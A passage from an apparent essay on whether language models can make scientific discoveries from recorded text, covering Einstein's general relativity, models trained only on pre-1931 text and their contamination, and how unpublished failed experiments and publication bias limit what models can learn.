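Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the anomaly, and Hall could choose his exponent. Einstein had nothing to adjust, because every quantity in his formula was already known. A measurement from the previous century could therefore be strong evidence for his new theory.

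The bending of starlight was a new prediction, which astronomers could test only during a total eclipse. Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to test it in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Norton points out that this was lucky for Einstein, because his draft theory predicted only half the correct bending. Two British expeditions made the measurement in 1919.

In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had already published a simpler rival theory that agreed with special relativity and kept the two kinds of mass equal.

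| | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion, arcseconds a century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge, arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, if light falls like matter | 0 | 0.87 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein's draft theory, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein's final theory, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Measured | 45 ± 5 | 1.98 and 1.61 |

The eclipse results were rougher than the table suggests. A third instrument gave about 0.93 arcseconds, but the astronomers discounted that result because the images were blurred. Later measurements have agreed closely with Einstein's value. Nordström had reasoned well from much the same evidence as Einstein, but observations contradicted his theory.

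Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, also began with a conflict between theories. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity. In relativity a particle's energy satisfies E² = (pc)² + (mc²)², where p is its momentum and m its mass, so E can be negative as well as positive. Dirac couldn't simply discard the negative solutions. In 1930 he suggested that unfilled negative-energy states would look like protons, the only positive particles then known, although protons are nearly 2,000 times as heavy as electrons. After others objected, he proposed a new particle in 1931. Carl Anderson photographed its track the next year, though he hadn't set out to test Dirac's idea.

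### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack something essential. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Its one known failure was in predicting Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by supposing there was an unseen planet, Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein's were new. Zahavy grants that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. He argues that Einstein reached those assumptions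 by simulating in his mind what an observer in a box would feel, and that language models can't do the same because they have no physical experience to draw on. He suggests giving them simulated worlds in which they can act.

Zahavy agrees that Einstein needed no new measurements. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient's symptoms. That may be enough for discoveries like Swanson's, which connected effects that others had already described.

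His point about error is partly right. A system that only fitted curves to planetary data would probably have settled for something like Hall's exponent. But there was evidence besides errors in the data. Anyone who read both theories could see that Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, and Zahavy himself thinks a model could spot this. The unexplained equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also in print. Neither would have changed a model's weights much during training, but a trained model could still reason about them at run time. Vulcan was not a satisfying explanation by 1907, after decades of failed searches.

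### Whether thought experiments need a body

The step about physical sensation is weaker. Norton argues that thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments", and that whatever they teach about nature comes from their premises. The box can be written out this way:

1. In a box accelerating through empty space, all released objects reach the floor together.
2. In a uniform gravitational field, they also reach the floor together.
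3. So falling objects can't reveal which of the two situations the physicist is in.
4. Nothing else can reveal it either, including light.
5. Light crossing the accelerating box curves towards the floor.
6. Therefore gravity bends light.

The first step follows from ordinary mechanics, and the second is the old rule about falling bodies. Only the fourth step is a leap, because it generalises from falling objects to everything else. No step involves what weight feels like, so a reasoner without a body could follow the argument.

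Few philosophers fully accept Norton's view. Rachel Cooper, in *Thought Experiments*, proposes instead that people adjust their picture of the world to fit a "what if" question and see whether a consistent model results. Even on her account, the reasoner needs a good model of the world, which need not come from having a body. Zahavy could reply, correctly, that an argument written out afterwards doesn't explain how Einstein thought of the fourth step. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. But that is evidence about how one person found the idea, and others might find it differently.

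Richard Feynman later derived the equations another way, largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory, as Balani and Panda (2026) note in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. His derivation involved no falling observer. However, he already knew the equations he was trying to derive, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1907.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes a model that was given a figure from work on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. The two fields shared no vocabulary that would have led a text search from one to the other. Farmer claims only that recognising that two structures are the same doesn't require a body, and acknowledges that one episode can't show how often models succeed. Einstein's insight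 that gravity and acceleration are one thing may have been of this kind, but he also had to build a new theory around it.

### Choosing which idea to pursue

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, share Zahavy's conclusion about current systems but explain it differently. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they found AI discoveries of the first two kinds and none of the third. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of judging which strange idea is worth years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write, and they cite move 37 and the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as examples of AI creativity.

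This explanation fits Einstein's history better than Zahavy's does. Many physicists knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, and several saw that the theory of gravity needed revising. Einstein was unusual in treating a discrepancy too small to measure as decisive and then working on it for eight years. Even his judgement needed correcting, because in 1913 he chose the wrong equations to pursue.

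Shalyt and colleagues add that scientists rarely write down how they make such choices, so models have little to learn from. In terms of the four readings, this is unrecorded evidence. Fuller records of research, including abandoned ideas, might provide it.

A recent physics result shows that language models can already help researchers derive new results from an existing theory. Physicists had a standard argument that certain amplitudes, numbers that determine how likely particles are to interact, are zero for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes a paper that shows the argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, and gives formulas for that case. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the researchers produced the paper with ChatGPT in less than three days and spent three weeks checking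 it. They needed no experiment because they were working out what a theory implies, not testing whether it is true of nature.

As one remedy, Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting models build theories in software that checks them for mathematical consistency. This would catch many bad ideas early, but it would not have caught Nordström's theory or some of the best ideas in modern particle physics, because they are mathematically consistent.

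### Well-motivated theories that failed

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces are aspects of a single force. Their theory, minimal SU(5), used the smallest symmetry group that could unify them. It explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's, which earlier theory had left as a coincidence. Many physicists thought the theory must be right because it was so elegant.

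The theory also implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years. Physicists tested this by monitoring 3,300 tonnes of water, which contains about 10³³ protons, in an Ohio salt mine. If the prediction were right, their detector should have recorded about a hundred decays a year. By 1983 it had found no convincing sign of the predicted decay, and later experiments have raised the minimum lifetime for that decay above 10³⁴ years. These results rule out the minimal version of the theory, though more complicated versions remain possible.

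Georgi and Glashow reasoned much as Einstein and Dirac had. They started from well-tested theories, noticed an unexplained coincidence and found a simple principle that explained it. If the detector had recorded proton decays, SU(5) would now be a standard example of what pure thought can achieve. People who cite general relativity as evidence of the power of reasoning are choosing from the theories that survived, and nobody has a complete list of those that failed.

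Every proposal here came from reasoning over existing evidence, so a model that lacked only the ability to run experiments could in principle have made any of them. Finding out which were right took new evidence from a telescope, a clinical trial or a tank of water. Mercury is a partial exception, because the decisive measurement had already been published and only the theory was missing. A model that has read the literature could likewise check new theories against old measurements, as long as it hadn't adjusted the theories to fit them.

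Famous successes can't show how often this kind of reasoning works. To measure that, researchers would have to fix the evidence in advance, hide the answer and count the failures as well as the successes. They have begun to do this with models trained only on old text.

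## Language models trained only on old text

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang, 2026) draws on a feature in Nature to describe the proposal and the first attempts at similar tests.

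The design is useful because the model has only the evidence already recorded and can't run new experiments. Einstein ran no experiments on gravity either, so the model would be in a similar position. If it reached his theory, then at least one great discovery needed only the written record and the ability to reason about it.

A more general version, the Einstein Test, could use any past breakthrough, such as evolution or quantum mechanics. After developers submit their system, a committee picks the breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. Testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

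This version does allow experiments. The system can ask for a measurement, and a team of experts supplies the result if scientists of the period could have obtained it. Otherwise, the system may design its own experiment, and the team has to get it done. A system that passed might therefore have relied on feedback from the world. Running the same system with and without these requests would show how much the experiments contributed.

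### Why a modern model can't just pretend

Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper. But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is linked to the question only through cause and effect. The wording also matters. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leaked less later knowledge when the prompt said "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when it told them to assume that May 1, 2009 was today's date, although the two instructions mean the same thing.

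Another option is to disguise the history. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, for example Einstein's relativistic mass or Hendrik Lorentz's aether. It was right 87% of the time with the real names. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless one, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. They concluded that the model was behaving as if it remembered the answers.

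That is probably most of the explanation, but the test had only 60 trials per condition, and two results don't fit. The model got the relativity case right every time even when it was disguised, so it either recognized the case or could judge it without recognizing it. Real names also helped in two cases that the researchers had constructed (83% against 25%), where there was presumably no history to remember, so meaningful names may help a model reason as well as recall.

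### A model from before 1900

For his Machina Mirabilis project, the independent AI researcher Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 only on text from before 1900. He hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as the thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating box.

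Zhang reports that the model occasionally produced interesting answers. One was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy, or quanta. But the model didn't develop the idea. Most of the time it failed, imitating the phrases of old physics texts without showing any grasp of how the phenomena were related.

Even the good answer may have been imitation. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, and the model may have applied this familiar phrase to light. Einstein also proposed that each packet's energy equals Planck's constant times the frequency of the light. This explains why faint violet light can free electrons from a metal when strong red light can't, which the idea of independent pulses alone doesn't explain.

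The prompts also revealed a good deal of the answer. The box was the hardest part of Einstein's reasoning to find, and a model that is given it only has to work out what follows. The description of an observation can also contain a hint. Anyone who explains the photoelectric effect today is likely to mention that brighter light doesn't produce faster electrons. This fact points strongly towards quanta, but Philipp Lenard reported it only in 1902, after the model's cutoff.

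Hassabis's proposal has a similar problem. Einstein published the principle of equivalence in 1907, so a complete library from 1911 would contain it. A model that passed would have finished the theory without finding its starting point. Zahavy already grants that models could plausibly do the deductive part, so a pass would not refute his argument. A cutoff of 1906 would test his argument much better, though the model would have to do about nine years of Einstein's work instead of four.

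### How capable the old-text models are

Hla's result provides very little evidence about the limits of training on text, because the model was so weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared Hla's model with their own TypewriterLM and with talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931. They tested the models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and asked them to explain historical events from before and after each model's cutoff.

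| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Harder school science questions | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 24% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 28% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 36% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 52% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would get about 25% of the science questions right. The science scores are for models that were only pretrained, and the recall scores are for versions also trained to follow instructions. Still, a model that scores at chance on school science can't be expected to invent quantum mechanics, whatever it was trained on.

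Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. Luo and colleagues rewrote some of a test in which models pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They used 1800s prose, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. This nearly halved the difference between them, but the modern model was still well ahead.

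*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) provides the best comparison between a model trained on old text and one trained on modern text. The developers trained talkie on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on web pages. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language understanding and working with numbers.

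Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors explain part of what remains. All the old text came from paper, and conventional scanning software garbles it. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

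Another test measured whether the old-text models could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s. Each prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than matching models trained on modern text and solved only very simple problems, but they improved slowly as they got larger. In one case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change is tiny, but no document from 1930 could have taught the model to program, so it had used the examples to do something new.

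The models' training text is also poorly suited to a test about relativity. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, while Einstein and Planck published in German. Royal Society papers make up just 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although the library books that supply most of the rest also include science. A model trained on such text could have the right cutoff date and still lack most of the physics Einstein had read.

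### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues' own results show that some modern text got into talkie's training data, although they call models like it "contamination-free by construction". When asked about 1936, talkie gave Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Modern text can get in through books with the wrong date, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books.

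TypewriterLM has better controls. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from its 54 billion tokens of text, but the finished model could still describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to multi-volume publications issued over many years. The library's catalogue can list every volume under the year the series began, so one from the 1960s may be labelled Victorian.

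This kind of mistake would be especially damaging for Hassabis's test. Einstein published his first full account of general relativity in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a German journal founded in the 1790s. A German collection with the same flaw could include that paper in the model's training text.

The recall test can easily miss such leaks. One model trained on text from 1800 to 1875 recalled no events from after its cutoff, but it recalled almost none from before it either. By the looser standard in the table, which doesn't require the correct year, talkie described about nine of 1,025 later events and TypewriterLM about seven of 1,168. Talkie had also recalled a much larger share of earlier events, so the difference isn't clear evidence that TypewriterLM's stricter filtering left it with less to leak. Some of these descriptions may also have been correct guesses from the wording of the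 question.

Another check measures how improbable descriptions of events from each year are under a model. For talkie, this "surprise" increases after 1930, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, found a gradual rise that began before the intended cutoff of 1840, because the court chronicles in the model's training text mostly end in 1820. Surprise also rose in other models of older text, including one trained on a collection that contained the test document. A rise in surprise is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data contains no text from after the cutoff.

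Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining, when a model learns to answer questions. Talkie first learned this from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers, and reinforcement learning favoured the highly rated ones. Finally, Talkie trained on conversations with another Claude model. An earlier version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites after this process. A modern style does little harm to a test of discovery, but a modern judge might also give higher ratings to answers that agree with modern physics, in which case the old model would have learned from feedback based on later experiments.

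Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by requiring every answer in the training data to use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge. The restriction hurt performance surprisingly little. In a comparison judged by another model, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that a modern model wrote without such a restriction.

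### What a success would show

If a model seemed to succeed, researchers would first need to check whether later text had leaked into its training data. They would also need to count the failures. If each answer has a 1% chance of sounding like modern physics, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 independent answers will, and a reader who knows the right theory can easily pick it out. In a fairer test, the model would choose its best answer before anyone compared it with what physicists later discovered.

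Scoring an AI system's theory is harder when the right answer is unknown. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests judging AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as their accuracy. Simplicity alone would have favoured Nordström's theory of gravity over Einstein's, though published measurements of Mercury's orbit counted against Nordström's.

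General relativity is an unusually favourable case for learning from text because such evidence was already in print. If a model found the theory, that would show that recorded evidence and reasoning can be enough to discover a fundamental theory, without testing ideas at run time. It wouldn't show that a model could find facts nobody had measured. If the model's training included any reinforcement learning, the result would again leave open whether imitation training alone is enough.

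Shalyt and colleagues also point out that models might rediscover old theories when the answer is withheld, yet produce nothing comparable in physics today. In that case, the remaining theories might be too complex to find, or impossible to test with any experiment that physicists can afford.

### What a failure would show

A failure would show that the model lacked something other than experiments, because Einstein reached the theory without doing any. Sutton might say that the model had never learned from the results of its own actions, which Einstein had done all his life. The model might also be too small, or not have been trained on the relevant papers. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, so researchers can't yet tell these explanations apart.

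Testing models on many discoveries of varying difficulty would make their failures more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the photocopying process. If larger models made the easier discoveries, failure at the hardest would look like a lack of skill. If models made none of them at any size, the view that text is insufficient would gain real support.

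There may not be enough old text to train a very capable model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than those that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026. Some researchers therefore prefer to test current models in invented worlds with hidden laws, where the answers aren't in the training text.

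Practice on mathematics could close some of the gap without revealing any later physics. A computer can generate problems in the algebra and calculus of 1911 and check the answers, so a model could learn from feedback. If that model then reached general relativity and an otherwise identical model without the practice did not, the critics of imitation training would have good evidence. The feedback would have come from calculation, without any new measurement of the physical world.

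## Failed experiments and laboratory detail that never reach print

A model trained on old text or today's journals can learn only what people put in print. Most experiments fail, and the failures usually stay in a notebook. If this unpublished evidence is what language models lack, people could supply it by typing up the notebooks.

### One laboratory's notebooks

A team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania did that in 2016. Alexander Norquist's chemistry laboratory there makes crystals that combine metal oxides with organic molecules. He says in an account by the college that a paper on five new compounds would describe five reactions, although the laboratory might have run a hundred. Only people with access to his notebooks could have learned from the other 95.

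The team put about 4,000 reactions from the previous decade into a database, many of them failures, and described each one by nearly 300 properties. They then trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for a boundary between the successes and the failures. To test it, they had it choose conditions for new combinations of ingredients and ran those reactions in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the program's choices succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the researchers' own. ChemistryViews adds that the program did just as well with organic molecules unlike those in the database, so it wasn't just copying the most similar past reaction.

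In this comparison, the program beat chemists who could remember years of their own failures and weren't relying on published papers. The result shows that written records can replace a good deal of laboratory experience, but it doesn't show how much worse a program would do with the published reactions alone. A 2021 talk about the same data, *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, reports that leaving out the failures makes a model overconfident. This is unsurprising because a model that sees only successes can get a perfect score in training by always predicting success.

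The researchers also turned the program into a flowchart that a chemist could read, which led to three new hypotheses. One was about polarizability, which is how easily an electric field distorts the charge in a molecule. Polarizability turned out to matter in a way they had not expected from their own experience. Like Swanson's papers on fish oil, the notebooks contained an idea that nobody had noticed, but only people inside the laboratory could have found this one.

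### Experiments that nobody thought to try

Even a complete set of notebooks contains only the reactions that somebody chose to run. Some of the same chemists later examined those choices in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). They looked at 5,010 published crystal structures that contain amines, a class of organic molecule. Chemists had used 415 different amines, but 70 of them accounted for 79% of the structures. In unpublished notebooks covering three years of work by three students, nearly all the reactions took place at pH 8, the value in the first published report.

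To test whether chemists favored certain amines because they worked better, the team ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen conditions, about ten for each of 55 amines. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%), so chemists seem to have kept using the popular ones mainly out of habit.

The team then trained one set of models on 467 reactions from the notebooks and another on 370 of the random ones, and tested both on 110 new reactions with unfamiliar amines.

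| | Trained on reactions people chose | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a working reaction, out of seven | 5 | 7 |

Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time, so the first model had learned little from three years of work. The test favoured the second model, though, because the test conditions were random too. In a follow-up with two amines for which each model made distinctive predictions of success, the notebook model did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20, against 12 for the other model. But it rarely predicted success outside familiar conditions, so it would have missed many of the reactions a chemist looking for new compounds would want to know about.

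Someone has to run the reaction at an untried pH to find out what happens, although the random choices here required no insight from a chemist or a machine.

Failed reactions can also help language models, but the gains so far are smaller. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) started with a model trained on US patents to predict the product of a reaction. The model was right about 55% of the time on a narrow family of reactions, and further training on 220 successful examples raised this to 68%. With only 22 successes, the same training didn't help, but reinforcement learning that also used 748 failures raised accuracy to 59%. When all 220 successes were available, reinforcement learning did worse than training the model to imitate them. A program calculated the failures in this test. On a second dataset, from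 real experiments, using the failures improved accuracy by one to about three percentage points.

### How much is missing

Fields that test hypotheses also lose many of their negative results. Daniele Fanelli's *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012) examined more than 4,600 papers that had tested a hypothesis. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that the share of those papers finding support for their hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, but that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. In an earlier sample, Fanelli's *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010) found that the share ranged from 70% in space science to 92% in psychology and psychiatry.

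A high share of positive results could mean that scientists hide negative ones, or that they are good at choosing hypotheses. Registered reports, which a journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result, provide a better test. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. But choosing hypotheses well is unlikely to explain the 96%. If a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, even psychologists who tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time.

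Many of the missing results never reach a journal because researchers don't write them up. ZME Science describes a Stanford analysis of 221 social science studies. Of the studies that found no effect, 65% were never written up and only 20% appeared in a journal. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published.

Suppose, for example, that scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their tests detect a true effect 80% of the time (their power) and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

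| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Negative result | 20 | 855 | 875 |

If journals publish only the positive results, 45 of the 125 published findings (36%) are wrong. Readers never see the 875 negative results, though only 20 of them (about 2%) are wrong. The 36% figure depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true. If half were true, only about 6% of the published findings would be wrong.

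The damage is worse when several laboratories test the same idea. Suppose five laboratories test one of these hypotheses and only one of them gets a positive result. A reader who sees only that paper and assumes nobody else tried will think the hypothesis has a 64% chance of being true, while a reader who sees all five results will put the chance at about one in 290. Better reasoning would not close this gap, because the first reader is missing the other four results.

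A language model trained on the literature is in much the same position as the first reader. Its training text also covers publication bias, so it can give less weight to a single surprising result. But it can't identify which 45 of the 125 findings are wrong without the missing results or new experiments.

### What papers leave out about methods

Published reports of positive results are often incomplete as well. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original scientists. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists were no help or didn't reply. Once work began, two thirds of the protocols needed changes, even though other experts had reviewed them in advance. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. A language model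 trained on all 53 papers would have had the same gaps and couldn't have asked the original scientists for the missing details.

Some of the missing detail is hard to write down even for someone who wants to. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Everyone who got a laser working had been in contact with somebody who had already built one, and even that was sometimes not enough. One reason was that the builders didn't know which details mattered. For example, the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without realising it was important.

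Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to state it. It can sometimes be put into words later, as happened with the laser. Once somebody had worked out that the lead must be short, one sentence could pass this on, and a photograph of a working laser might have done so earlier. In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks* (2019), Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues tried to recover some tacit knowledge deliberately. They reconstructed the failed and partly failed attempts from a search for the best way to make HKUST-1, a well-known porous material. The search had produced HKUST-1 with the highest surface area reported at the time. They then used machine learning to extract from these attempts the unwritten guidelines that chemists follow.

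In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) apply Collins's argument to language models. They argue that new scientific knowledge first forms in conversations among small groups of experts, and that models can't or don't get access to these conversations. For a 2014 study, Collins sent physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. One of the physicists called it "professionally done", but they all ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper and the journal mostly cited each other, and it read like other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne suggest that a model that judged the paper only by its text wouldn't dismiss it.

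But a model could find most of these warning signs in writing, since citation records and an author's other papers are public. Language models routinely learn patterns that have no exact threshold, so they don't need the fixed rule that Collins and Thorne say nobody could give for how much self-citation is too much. Their objection is stronger for things that experts only say aloud, such as which result a rival group has failed to repeat. Even then the obstacle is access to the conversation, and Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of it, which a laboratory could give to a model.

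They also claim that models began to solve a trick version of a famous probability puzzle because of new human writing about the puzzle, not better reasoning. That may be true of this puzzle, but it can't explain the mathematical proofs of 2026, which nobody had written down before.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that search tools let a model look up more, but only what someone has recorded. Their main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which impressive measurements were caused by the shape of the sample, and which families of materials several groups have quietly given up on. A model can't learn any of this from the papers, so it may confidently recommend a material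 that other laboratories have already abandoned.

Bisht and colleagues conclude that a literature filtered for success can't teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis. This goes too far, because a model can at least learn what giving up looks like from retractions and from histories of failed ideas such as Vulcan. Their point about particular materials is harder to answer, because a model can't learn which battery recipe fails from general lessons about failure. Their evidence includes the Haverford study, where the remedy was to use the notebooks. They want a similar record for AI, with every hypothesis a system generates entered in a central register before anyone tests it. Automated laboratories that log every run could also help.

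### Giving a model the records

If missing records are what holds models back, supplying them should make a large difference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this in AI research. They collected 2,653 records from nine experimental set-ups, such as training a small language model or making a trained one run faster. Each record gave the starting system, a change made to it, and how much the change helped or hurt. They added the records to a language model's prompt, without changing its weights, and asked it to predict the results of changes it had not seen.

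The researchers measured how well the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across the five set-ups where the model received records from the same set-up, the average score rose from 0.506 without records to 0.774 with them. In one set-up, they compared 13 language models, which scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Raising one model's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

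This is the best evidence that a lack of records, rather than of reasoning ability, can be the main obstacle. But AI research is a favourable case because the experiments ran on computers, so code and settings describe them almost completely. A record of a failed chemical reaction, by contrast, may not mention that the glassware was damp. Producing the AI research records also required about 172,000 hours of computation on H100 chips, a type of processor that AI companies use for training.

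For each of five set-ups that trained small language models, records from the other four also helped, raising the average score from 0.63 to 0.73. A simple method that copied the results of the most similar past experiments scored 0.36, worse than the language model did with no records. Similar changes can have opposite effects in different systems, so the model needed its general knowledge to judge which old results still applied.

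### Facts seen only once

The amine study suggests that the hundredth record of a popular reaction is worth less than the first record of an unusual one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about language models in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They start from an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20/200, or 10%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how much is missing from the data.

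An earlier theory used this estimate to explain why language models make false statements. A model whose probabilities match its data should produce new statements about as often as the data contains facts seen once, and the theory assumed that almost all such statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that in science some unseen statements are plausible, and some of those are true. If a fifth of a model's plausible guesses are true, it makes one discovery for every four mistakes. Leaving out small corrections for sample size, they show that

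α(1 − ρ)(m − e) ≤ expected chance of a discovery ≤ β(m + e)

Here m is the share of facts seen once, and e measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible guess is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that aren't plausible. With m = 0.3, e = 0.05, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of a discovery is between about 1% and 18%. That range is so wide that the theory is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

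Researchers trained two open-weight models to work out the formula of a material from its elements, its properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The models were tested on formulas that first appeared in a public database after the training data ended. They found more of these formulas when more of the training examples had a combination of elements that appeared nowhere else in the data, even when the total number of different combinations stayed the same. The result was the same in a similar test, where the models had to find a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given level of gene activity.

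When the researchers tested a model on unseen materials from the original database, wrong answers increased along with right ones. The benefit also disappeared when they trained a model on the same examples three or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate. The discoveries were easy, since the model already had the elements and needed only the proportions. Still, in the first stage the models learned purely by imitating recorded answers, and they found formulas that weren't in their data, which counts against the strongest version of the claim about imitation training. But in real use the correct answers wouldn't be known, so someone would have to test each formula to separate the discoveries from the mistakes.

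### Predicting results from what is already published

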